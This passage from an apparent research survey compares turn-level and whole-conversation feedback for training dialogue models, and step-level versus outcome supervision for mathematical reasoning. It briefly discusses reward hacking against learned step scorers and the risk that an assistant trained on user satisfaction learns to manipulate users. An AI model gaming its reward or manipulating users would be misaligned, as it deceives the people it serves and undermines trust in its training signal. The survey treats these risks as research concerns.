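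These averages allow a rough estimate of the time each method needs for the preference question. Distinguishing BlenderBot3B from the Reddit model would take about 10 turn-by-turn choices, or less than 20 minutes of work, compared with 38 self-chat judgements, or about 40 minutes. Self-chats are faster for the other two comparisons. The reply-length comparison would take about 10 minutes with self-chats and an hour turn by turn, and the model-size comparison would take about 7 hours with self-chats and 60 hours turn by turn. These estimates leave out the time to train workers and treat choices within a conversation as independent, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

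People also have to talk with the models before anyone can compare the conversations. Researchers can use each conversation in more than one comparison, since 20 conversations with each of two models make 400 possible pairs. But judging all 400 pairs reveals little about how the models behave in other conversations, because the pairs all come from the same 40.

### What a shared history hides

When two models are compared turn by turn, both answer a conversation history that both have helped to write. Older tests had a similar weakness, since they compared single replies that models gave to conversations written by people. Li and colleagues objected that such tests cannot show whether a model repeats itself. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, added that the model never has to deal with its own earlier replies. Letting workers continue the conversation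 from the reply they chose solves only part of this problem.

Suppose model A mentions its dog in every reply, while model B raises new subjects. The first mention is charming, but by the fourth the user is bored. In a conversation with A alone, the sixth reply follows five mentions of the dog. If workers choose each model's reply half the time, the sixth reply follows only two or three mentions. As workers tire of the dog, they also choose B more often, which makes the history A responds to more varied. When A is deployed alone, all the earlier replies are its own, and its repetition may get worse because language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them.

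A mixed history can also make one model look responsible for the other's statements. If the worker chooses a reply from A that mentions having two dogs, and B later replies that it has never had a pet, B seems to contradict itself, although it might have been consistent in its own conversation.

The imbalance grows when one model is clearly better. If two models are equally likely to win each turn, each has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of having written all five replies before the sixth. If one model wins 82% of turns, that chance is 37% for the stronger model and about 0.02% for the weaker one. Workers therefore almost never see how the weaker model performs in a conversation where it wrote all the earlier replies. This did not hide the difference in the fine-tuning comparison, because the fault was already visible in single replies.

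The study cannot show how much repetition raters miss when they choose between replies one turn at a time. Smith and colleagues' published settings for self-chats prevented models from reusing three-token sequences, which removes most word-for-word repetition. Six replies also leave little time for other kinds of repetition to build up. The result on reply length comes closest to showing that some differences become easier to see over a whole conversation.

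Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, avoided mixed histories by giving up turn-by-turn comparison. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 messages each. Because people talked to each chatbot separately, these conversations do not provide the identical histories needed for a controlled comparison of two replies. A dialogue tree would give both replies the same history and still let each model continue the conversation alone.

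### From ranking models to training them

The most sensitive evaluation method may not produce the most useful training data, because an evaluation combines hundreds of judgements into one verdict about a model, while training uses each judgement to make particular replies more or less likely. A conversation with six turn-by-turn choices gives six pairs of replies, each pair answering the same history, and all six pairs are suitable for DPO. A comparison of two whole conversations of six replies each gives only one label for all twelve replies, most of which answer different histories.

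The difference in what people notice probably carries over to models trained on their labels. Training on labels collected at each turn should help a model stay relevant and answer what the user just said, but it should be less effective against faults that become annoying only through repetition. This also applies to single-path data such as Anthropic's, although the history does not mix two models' styles when both replies come from the same model.

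Bias in the labels matters more in training than in evaluation. If readers favour longer replies regardless of content, an evaluation ranks a wordy model too highly, but training on the same judgements makes the model wordier. The wording of the question can also change the labels. Li and colleagues showed about 20 workers the same pair of conversations with each of several questions. When asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the most common answer, compared with 86.7% when asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to pick the more interesting.

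In the single-model tests, workers' ratings of later replies were more closely related to their final scores for the whole conversation than their ratings of earlier replies were, which suggests that they remembered the end best. If so, a training method that spreads the final score evenly over all turns would give early replies credit or blame that mostly belongs to late ones.

The win rates themselves do not transfer to modern assistants, because the models were far weaker and the workers were making small talk in character, with no problem to solve. The study also did not test whether people can recognise a good clarifying question before they see its result.

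### Turn and conversation judgements of newer assistants

*InterMT*, which includes ratings of both individual turns and whole conversations, is the closest recent work to a direct comparison. Models trained to predict one kind of judgement could also predict the other, so the two overlap, but models trained on whole conversations did this better than models trained on turns. Some conversations whose individual replies scored highly still drifted in style or skipped important steps, which ratings of separate turns would not reveal.

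Language models were poor substitutes for these raters. In pairwise comparisons, several leading models of early 2025 agreed with people about 53% of the time on both turns and whole conversations, barely better than guessing. When the models gave numerical scores instead, their correlation with human judgements was low, at about 0.2 for turns and 0.15 for conversations. Someone who replaces human raters with a model therefore can't assume that showing it the whole conversation will bring its judgements closer to those of people.

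*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where ordinary users compare two anonymous models. The site publishes votes on whole conversations and reactions to single messages, so researchers could check how well the two agree. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of the site's votes in French. Only 11% came after more than one user message, so most of these votes on whole conversations are judgements of a single reply.

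Answers with more bold text tended to win, but much less so in longer conversations. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed with length. This would fit the idea that formatting affects first impressions and then loses its influence. But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

Judging only the first turn can also misrank current models by how many tasks they eventually solve. *UserSWE* (2026) tested coding agents over up to eight turns and counted the tasks they solved. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6-Astra was last through the third turn but first by the eighth, when all four had solved between 76.4% and 81.9% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in the first turn. These are task results, not human preferences, but they show that a rater who saw only the first turn would have little basis for predicting which agent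 would finish ahead.

Whole-conversation judgements can also hide important differences between turns. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people chose between a human-written and a model-written reply at each of 23 turns. The share who preferred the model's reply ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no significant trend over the conversation. A single overall verdict would not show which replies to encourage. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) similarly objects that conversation-level scores can dilute the few turns that may decide whether a user is satisfied.

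## Supervising each step in mathematical reasoning

A language model usually writes its solution to a mathematical problem as a series of steps, and researchers give feedback on those steps in much the same ways as on the turns of a conversation. The problem and the steps so far are the history, the next step is the reply, and alternative next steps are siblings. Feedback on individual steps is called process supervision, and feedback on the final answer alone is called outcome supervision.

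A mathematical solution differs from a conversation mainly in having no second speaker. Each new history is the old one with a step added, so its value equals Q(h,a), and the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. In a conversation, the user replies before the next turn, so Q(h,a) is an average over everything the user might write. Resets are also exact in mathematics because only the text has to be restored. A program can usually check the final answer, whereas few conversations end in a result that anyone can check. These differences make mathematics the cleanest setting for measuring what feedback on steps adds, but a method can succeed there by relying on something that conversations lack.

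### Human labels for each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and, among the solutions with a right answer, those with a mistake in the reasoning. Annotators produced the step labels by marking the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions after some cleaning.

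An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or one of the reward models helped choose among them.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
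|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then learning from the best whole solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then learning from the best step at each point | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

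Training that checked only final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training to imitate full human solutions, but the reasoning was worse. One solution reached the right number after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Using the outcome reward model removed most such faults, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

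The last two rows compare whole-solution selection with a single-path method. In the first, the model wrote 96 complete solutions and learned from the one that the outcome reward model scored highest. In the second, it wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued only from the best, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with replies. The two methods did about equally well, given that the estimates of faulty reasoning are uncertain by several points. When the models answered without choosing among 96 attempts, the one trained on whole solutions gave fewer wrong answers (31.2% against 34.4%).

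In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. For each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its picks were right. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

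The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions, some with a label for each step and some with a single label for the whole solution. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so marking the whole attempt as wrong gives a model little information compared with marking where the error is. They believe that Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap because that study had too few step labels.

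OpenAI's labellers at first worked on something closer to a tree. They labelled several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen good one. The alternatives were often repetitive, and many solutions made reasonable statements without progressing towards an answer. Lightman and colleagues dropped this design after about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total, and had people label complete solutions instead. They chose mostly solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. In experiments with small models, choosing solutions this way had about the same effect as collecting 2.6 times as much data. The best-known dataset of step labels therefore consists almost entirely of linear transcripts, and Lightman and colleagues gained more from choosing the right transcripts than from collecting alternative steps.

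### Labels from rollouts

Lightman and colleagues tested how well a reward model picks solutions, but did not use it to train the model that writes them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did both, and replaced the human labellers with rollouts. A second model finishes the problem N times from each step of a solution, and a program checks the answers. A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise.

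They trained on hard labels from eight rollouts, mainly for convenience, since the two kinds of label gave about equally good reward models. But extra rollouts can make hard labels less accurate, because a single success is enough to mark a step as correct. Suppose a step contains a mistake from which one rollout in ten recovers. The chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four rollouts and 57% with eight. In a check against people's judgements of 160 steps, hard labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more. The 86% figure comes from a completing model with 70 billion parameters, while the one that labelled the training data had 7 billion.

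Even so, the labels were useful. Reinforcement learning with a reward at each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. With an outcome reward model, it reached 31.3% and 81.8%. A reward model trained on the automatic labels was also better at picking correct MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K. But the automatic dataset was four times larger, and its solutions came from models like the ones under test, whereas OpenAI's labellers had judged solutions from GPT-4, so this comparison doesn't show whether rollouts label steps better than people do.

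The same mismatch appeared during training. Before reinforcement learning, the process reward model picked correct solutions more often than a majority vote on 500 MATH problems (37.3% against 35.1%). Afterwards it did worse than the vote (41.1% against 42.3%). Only the policy had improved, which is the same kind of covariate shift that occurs with dialogue data.

### Scoring one step or comparing two

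A label on a single step is absolute, so annotators can assign it without comparing the step to an alternative from the same point in the solution. Linear transcripts are therefore sufficient for PRM800K. Absolute labels also let a trainer compare the fourth step of one solution with the second step of another, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

Two absolute labels can measure different things. A human labeller judges whether a step is correct and useful. A rollout label estimates the step's value, which is how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point. The rollout label is therefore low for a correct step in an approach that the model cannot finish, and high for a mistake that the model usually repairs.

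The value of a step also depends on the steps before it. Suppose a careless step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, while a good idea in a nearly hopeless solution raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. The careless step has the higher value, but its advantage is −0.1, while the good idea's is +0.2. Comparing siblings removes the influence of earlier steps because siblings share them. Subtracting the value before the step does the same without a sibling, so a trainer who has rollouts from two successive points in one solution doesn't need comparisons.

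### Continuing from the wrong attempt

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built UltraInteract, a dataset that looks more like a conversation. It contains 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. At each turn, they sample complete attempts at the problem from a model until they have one correct and one incorrect. The branch with the correct attempt ends there. The incorrect attempt is followed by the output of a Python program and a critique by GPT-4, and the model tries again with the earlier attempts and feedback in its history. The process stops after at most five turns.

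Unlike Anthropic's helpfulness data, UltraInteract continues from the worse attempt, so it consists largely of recovery from mistakes. Each turn adds only two attempts, so five turns need 10, whereas a full binary tree would need 62. Stopping after a correct attempt loses nothing because the problem is solved. But a good reply rarely ends a conversation, so a dialogue dataset built this way would never show what should follow one. Of the 72,583 problems with collected interactions, about 53% ended at the first turn and 21% went to the fifth.

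Yuan and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate correct attempts, and found it better to discard the earlier turns at this stage. They then tried three methods of training it on the pairs. DPO lowered the average score over a dozen tests from 46.5 to 44.5. KTO, which treats each attempt as good or bad by itself, raised it to 48.8, and a related method called NCA raised it to 48.1.

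They trace the failure of DPO to its indifference to absolute levels. Its loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and the rejected attempt widens, even if both become less probable, and in their runs both did. This matters less in conversation, where a question has many acceptable answers, than in mathematics, where probability taken from a correct solution will mostly go to wrong ones. Their reward model points the same way. To the usual loss they added two terms that push the score of a correct attempt above zero and that of an incorrect one below it:

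−log σ(r(h,a) − r(h,b)) − log σ(r(h,a)) − log σ(−r(h,b)).

With these terms, accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard test for reward models rose from 77.5% to 87.0%. On ordinary chat it stayed at about 96%.

All three methods, including DPO, helped on problems that allowed several turns. The share of mathematical problems solved by the fifth turn rose from 28.4% to 32.4% with DPO, 38.7% with NCA and 43.6% with KTO. Practice at recovering from mistakes is a plausible reason. But the starting model had seen only single turns, and the preference training also included 340,000 pairs from another dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of multi-turn data in general. The feedback was also unusually good because GPT-4 could see the correct answer when it wrote its critique, whereas a user who needs help usually can't. *Regressing the Relative Future*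 later reused UltraInteract's prompts to train dialogue models.

### Estimating a step's value by starting again from it

In PPO, the reinforcement learning method that OpenAssistant used, a second network predicts the final score from each point in the text, and these predictions are used to compute the advantages. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced that network with rollouts. The current policy finishes the problem nine times from every step of a solution, and the share of successful attempts is used as the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the difference between successive values, and every token in the step receives the same advantage. The rollouts are used only to estimate values, not as direct training data for the policy. A solution with ten steps needs about 90 rollouts.

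Nine rollouts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is θ, the share of successes among K independent rollouts has variance θ(1−θ)/K. Suppose that four of nine rollouts succeed before a step and six of nine succeed after it. The estimated values are 0.44 and 0.67, with standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.16. The estimated advantage is 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.23, which is too large to tell from this step alone whether it helped. Reducing the standard error of the advantage to 0.05 would take nearly 190 rollouts from each point.

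Training can use such noisy estimates because they are right on average, and their errors partly cancel over thousands of steps. A value network's errors don't cancel in the same way. Kazemnejad and colleagues treated estimates from 256 rollouts per point as the true values and tested how often each method picked the best of five sibling steps. For most of training, PPO's network picked it little more often than chance (one in five), while the nine rollouts usually found it. The network was worst late in a solution, where the text differs most from its training data. Rollouts become more accurate there because less of the solution remains undecided.

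They also counted how often each estimate came within 0.05 of the true value. The rollouts' estimates did so for 70% to 90% of steps, and the network's for 65% at best. The rollouts' high rate depends as much on the problems as on the method. An estimate from nine rollouts is a multiple of one ninth, so for a step with a true value of 0.5, the nearest possible estimates, 0.44 and 0.56, are both more than 0.05 away. The rate can be this high only if most steps leave success nearly certain or nearly impossible, and Kazemnejad and colleagues did find that most steps have almost no advantage, positive or negative. If conversations are similar, branching at every turn would put most of the effort into turns that barely affect the outcome.

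Rollouts made each round of training take up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Even so, the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.5 times as fast as PPO did, and the smaller one 3 times as fast. Both also ended with higher accuracy than models trained with GRPO or a version of DPO.

In dialogue, the difference between successive values would include the user's contribution. If the assistant asked a sensible question and the user gave a useless answer, the value would fall, and the drop would be wrongly attributed to the question. Estimating the question's advantage properly also requires sampling several user replies to it.

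### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both step rewards and tree search while developing its best-known reasoning model, but abandoned both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy finds ways to score well without solving the problem, and retraining the reward model to prevent this complicates the rest of the training. Tree search is harder in text than in chess because there are far more possible continuations. It also depends on a learned value model, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, notes that the difficulty of training one kept the policy from improving itself through search. DeepSeek kept GRPO,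 with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format.

This report describes engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from a team with good reason to want the methods to work. How much weight it deserves depends on the source of the step scores. The warning about reward hacking applies to *Math-Shepherd*, where a fixed network scores the steps and soon becomes outdated as the policy changes. It applies much less to VinePPO, which has no learned judge and counts only answers that pass the check. Defining a step is also less of a problem there, because VinePPO can estimate a value after any token, and a badly placed step boundary only wastes rollouts. The remaining problem is the amount of compute the rollouts require.

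Simple rules like these can't score a conversation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek itself added learned preference models in the last stage of R1's training to judge helpfulness and safety. A developer of a dialogue assistant will probably need a learned judge either way, and only has to decide whether it should score turns or whole conversations.

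Uesato and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained on an outcome such as users' overall satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into being satisfied. If a person instead judges each action when it happens, the assistant isn't rewarded for the action's later effects on the user. Rollout labels lack this benefit, because they give a manipulative turn a high score whenever manipulation leads to a high rating. Adding branches would only identify the effective manipulations more precisely. The problem rarely arises in mathematics, where bad steps seldom help to reach the right answer.

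### When feedback on the outcome is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step feedback, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the data meet a standard coverage condition. They conclude that if step feedback does better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

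Coverage concerns how often the data contain what a new policy would do. The standard condition is that, for every policy under consideration,

(how often the policy reaches h and replies a) / (how often the data contain h followed by a) ≤ C

at every step, for some moderate constant C. A much stricter condition would bound the same ratio for entire sequences of steps, where the ratios for single steps multiply. Researchers had assumed that learning from outcomes needs the strict version, and the achievement of the proof is to manage with the weaker one.

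The weaker condition is much easier to meet when many paths lead to the same state, as in chess, where different move orders can produce the same position. In dialogue, the history is the whole conversation so far, so two different conversations never arrive at the same history. The history and reply at the last turn therefore identify the entire sequence, and the two conditions become the same. Suppose a better policy asks clarifying questions five times as often as the one that produced the data. The ratio is a harmless 5 after one turn, but after ten turns with the same disproportion it is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The theorem still holds, though its guarantee is very weak with a C that large. A step-by-step solution has the same problem if its full text is treated as the state.

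The ratio could stay small if only a few facts about the history mattered, such as whether the user has pasted the error message, because many conversations would then count as one state. But single-path data contain no history that follows a rejected reply, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that would sometimes give that reply. Collecting conversations from the current policy keeps the ratio at 1 for that policy, though not for a better one that behaves differently. Without good coverage, outcome labels are no longer guaranteed to be nearly as good as step labels. This doesn't show that step labels are better in dialogue, because poor coverage hampers learning from them too.

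Jia and colleagues' second result applies when one can run rollouts or check answers. Any policy's advantage function can then serve as an optimal reward for steps. For a written solution the reason is short. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before, so in the sum over all steps everything cancels except

final score − V(opening).

The second term is fixed, so maximising the summed advantages is the same as maximising the final score. Summing the values themselves would not work, because a solution with a value of 0.9 could gain another 4.5 by adding five steps that leave its value unchanged and so have zero advantage. In a conversation, the sum also includes chance changes in value from the user's replies at each turn, but these average to zero as long as the users behave like those used to estimate the values.

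### Branching after the reasoning passage

Current models often write a long passage of reasoning and then a short answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, branch only where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. For each problem, the model writes K passages of reasoning and then M answers from each passage. Each passage's score is the average score of its answers, and GRPO normalises these averages across the K passages. Each answer also gets its own advantage.

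Their analysis concerns the noise in a passage's advantage. Suppose a passage leads to a right answer 60% of the time. One answer gives it a score of 0 or 1, with a standard error of 0.49. Writing more passages makes the group average more accurate but leaves this error where it was, while writing four answers halves it. As K grows, the variance of the advantage approaches

σ² / (M·s²),

where σ² is the variance of the scores after that passage and s² is the variance of true quality between passages. Only M can bring this down to zero. The formula is an approximation that works best for large M, and it describes one passage at a time. Errors can also cancel across many passages during training, so it doesn't prove that 16 passages with one answer each must teach less than four passages with four.

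The experiments compared those two designs. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 70.6% on GSM8K when trained with four passages with four answers each, and 65.1% with 16 passages with one answer each. The branched design also cut the time per training step from 225 seconds to 133. With a newer model of 4 billion parameters, mathematical accuracy was nearly equal (18.1% and 17.9%), and the branched design took 55% of the time. The time saving is therefore more certain than the gain in accuracy.

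That saving depends on the shared text being long and the repeated part being short. When a conversation branches at the first turn, little of the text is shared, so continuing one opening reply four times takes almost as much work as holding four separate conversations. Branching takes little work only near the end of a conversation, or inside a single turn, between the assistant's reasoning and its reply.

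Tree search has also returned. *DeepSearch* (2025) trains on trees of solutions with checkable answers, and chooses where to expand by looking across the whole tree instead of descending from the root each time. For wrong solutions to learn from, it picks those the model wrote most confidently, which gave scores 0.86 points higher on average than picking at random. OpenAI's labellers had concentrated on convincing mistakes for the same reason. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search as the most effective way to produce step labels, a more modest use than the one DeepSeek abandoned. Most training still doesn't use tree search or step labels. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the usual methods give every token in a solution the same signal, and treats it as an open question whether integrating learned value estimates more closely would work better.

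Written proofs have no final number to check, so rollouts cannot label their steps in the usual way. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels grounded in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. The verifier can also name the type of mathematical error in a failing step. This method addresses DeepSeek's objection that nobody can reliably judge an intermediate step, but only for arguments that can be translated into Lean.

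## Whole-conversation comparisons in a simulated classroom

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and DeepSeek found that feedback on the answer was enough to train a strong model. Conversations rarely have an answer to check, but a judge can say which of two finished conversations went better. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues trained a simulated teacher on such judgements, and it did better than teachers trained on comparisons of sibling replies.

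### The teacher and the student

Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, first wrote complete lessons on topics such as photosynthesis, the Cold War and the Taj Mahal. Its instructions gave each student a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, and a reaction to other methods, such as anxiety or rudeness. The teacher also had preferences and did not know the student's. Many of the teachers taught badly, including one who told a student who asked to discuss the periodic table that "class discussions are a waste of time."

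The researchers fine-tuned two copies of T5, a much smaller model, to play the teacher and the student, and after that trained only the teacher. The two models generated pairs of lessons, with both lessons in a pair starting from the same opening. Gemini picked the better one based on how clear and enthusiastic the teaching was and whether the student felt free to ask questions and disagree. The experiment measures how well the teacher meets these criteria in Gemini's judgment, not how much a student learns.

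Two models were trained on these choices. A preference model takes two finished lessons and estimates the probability that the first is better. A Bradley-Terry reward model takes one finished lesson and scores it.

### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) looks for a teacher that no other teacher can beat. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that the judge prefers a lesson by teacher π to one by teacher π′. MTPO seeks the π that achieves

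max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ].

No teacher can guarantee more than one half, because every teacher ties with a copy of itself. A teacher that guarantees one half is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no opponent can gain by playing differently. The full objective also penalises each side, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model π₀, and this leaves exactly one equilibrium.

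To improve single replies, the method needs a value for unfinished lessons. There is no score to predict, so Shani and colleagues define the value against an opponent:

Q(h,a) = P(a lesson that continues from h with reply a beats a complete lesson by the opponent) − drift penalty.

The opponent starts from the opening, not from h, and in training it is the current teacher itself. A reply at the fifth turn therefore competes with whole lessons, including those that took a different course from the first turn. The update is

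new π(a|h) ∝ π₀(a|h)^(ηβ) · π(a|h)^(1−ηβ) · e^(η·Q(h,a)),

where η sets the size of the step. The first two factors hold the new teacher near the starting and current ones, and the third favours replies that lead to winning lessons.

In an invented example, the teacher opens 80% of lessons with a lecture and 20% with a question about the student's interests. Lessons that open with a lecture beat the teacher's average lesson 45% of the time, and those that open with a question beat it 70% of the time. (The overall win rate must be 50% because the teacher's lessons are being compared with each other.) With η = 2 and no drift penalty, the weights are 0.8 × e^0.9 = 1.97 for lectures and 0.2 × e^1.4 = 0.81 for questions, so the share of lessons that open with a question rises from 20% to 29%.

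With exact values, repeated updates provably approach the equilibrium, and the bound on the remaining distance shrinks roughly as one over the number of updates. Nobody can compute exact values for a language model, so the practical version estimates them. The current teacher teaches two lessons starting from each opening, and the preference model compares them. As in PPO, a second network, called a critic, predicts the result from each point in the lesson, and these predictions are used to calculate an advantage for every turn. The method therefore turns one comparison of whole lessons into separate feedback on each turn, without any branching after the opening.

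A variant called MTPO-τ uses a blend of the current and starting teachers in this self-play. Shani and colleagues also trained a teacher by multi-turn RLHF, which works the same way except that the reward model scores each finished lesson.

### Two baselines built from sibling replies

For two baselines, the researchers sampled two teacher replies at each turn. In the first, Gemini predicted from the lesson so far which reply would lead to a better lesson. In the second, the lesson continued to its end from each reply, and Gemini compared the two finished lessons. They trained a teacher on each kind of label with ordinary RLHF, and another with Nash-MD, an earlier single-turn method that also seeks an equilibrium.

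Flan-T5 XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, judged most of the results. The table gives each teacher's win rate over three training runs. The sibling baselines shown are their RLHF versions.

| Winner | Against the starting teacher | Against siblings, replies judged | Against siblings, endings judged | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | 60.1% | 59.2% | – |
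| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 58.8% |

MTPO's 60.4% over the second baseline is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs of runs. Multi-turn RLHF's results vary by five or six points, so its lead over the sibling baselines is less certain.

Gemini Ultra then judged a smaller set of teachers and found larger gaps. With 770 million parameters, MTPO-τ beat the first sibling baseline 72.3% of the time and multi-turn RLHF 71.2% of the time. With 3 billion parameters, it beat multi-turn RLHF 86.1% of the time and the same sibling baseline about 94% of the time (the two published figures differ slightly). Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so these figures measure success at exactly what the teachers were trained to do. This test left out the second baseline, which used siblings whose endings Gemini had seen. Only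 the weaker judge made that comparison, which is the most informative one.

### Early effects and stale values

Shani and colleagues suggest three reasons why the sibling baselines did worse. One is that a judge, like a person, can hardly tell how a single reply will affect the rest of the lesson. They take the poor results of Nash-MD, which lost to RLHF on both kinds of sibling label, as a sign of this. They think that Nash-MD, when trained with an inaccurate preference model, moves further from the starting teacher than RLHF does.

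The second baseline, the teacher trained on endings, did no better than the one trained on bare replies, even though Gemini no longer had to predict anything. It won 48.5% of their comparisons. Noise may have cancelled the benefit. If one reply leads to a good lesson 60% of the time and its sibling 50% of the time, the better reply has the better ending in 30% of single comparisons, the worse reply has it in 20%, and the endings are equally good or bad in the rest. Comparisons of separate lessons are at least as noisy, since those lessons can differ at every turn. But MTPO can average the noise over the new lessons that the teacher holds throughout training. The preference model judges these lessons without further labels from Gemini.

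Their second reason is that value estimates become outdated. The endings in the second baseline depend on how the teacher behaved when the data were collected. In the earlier example of the crashing script, asking for the error message was worse than guessing for an assistant that misread most messages, but better for one that read most of them correctly. If training improves the assistant's reading, labels collected beforehand still mark guessing as the better choice.

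*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned from 10,000 rollouts to estimate the value of an agent's actions, and the agent then trained against those estimates. The estimated rewards kept rising, but the success rate peaked and then fell because the agent had drifted too far from the behaviour in the rollouts. Training several value models on different parts of the data did not prevent this.

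Staleness is therefore a plausible cause of the second baseline's weakness. A trainer can address it by collecting new continuations of both siblings with the current policy, so it is not a reason to avoid siblings.

### When one score is not enough

Their third reason is that siblings are compared only with each other, and never with replies on other paths through the tree. Where each finished conversation has a single score, this does no harm. As with solutions in mathematics, the advantages add up to the final score minus the value of the opening, on average over the user's replies. Using the old policy's values and averaging over the new policy's conversations gives

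V_new(opening) − V_old(opening) = average of the sum of A_old(h,a) over all turns.

Shani and colleagues prove a version of this equation that includes the drift penalty. The result means a policy improves if it shifts towards replies that are better than average given the conversation so far, so there is no need to compare the fifth turn of one lesson with the fifth turn of another.

The argument depends on having a score, but some preferences can't be expressed as scores. Suppose the judge prefers lesson A to lesson B 60% of the time, B to lesson C 90% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

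Now the teacher's first reply leads either to lesson C or to a second choice between lessons A and B. A method that compares only siblings picks A over B at the second choice, then compares A with C at the first choice and always picks C. The resulting teacher loses 90% of the time to any teacher who gives lesson B. At equilibrium, the teacher gives A and B four times in nine each and C once in nine, and no opponent can beat this mix more than half the time.

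MTPO's value function corrects the choice between A and B. If the current teacher gives C in 80% of lessons and A and B in 10% each, A beats a lesson drawn from that teacher only 19% of the time, while B does so 81% of the time. The update therefore favours B, even though B loses to its sibling A.

Such cycles are a realistic concern when language models are the judges. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports intransitive preferences in their feedback and develops a training method for several criteria at once. Gemini's instructions for the classroom also combined several qualities, and people or models can easily produce a cycle when they weigh more than one.

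However, the classroom results give little evidence that cycles caused the gap. Multi-turn RLHF gives every finished lesson a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Yet its win rates over the two sibling baselines were almost the same as MTPO's. The eight teachers in the full comparison also form a ranking in which each one beats all the others below it. Individual lessons could still form cycles that disappear in these averages.

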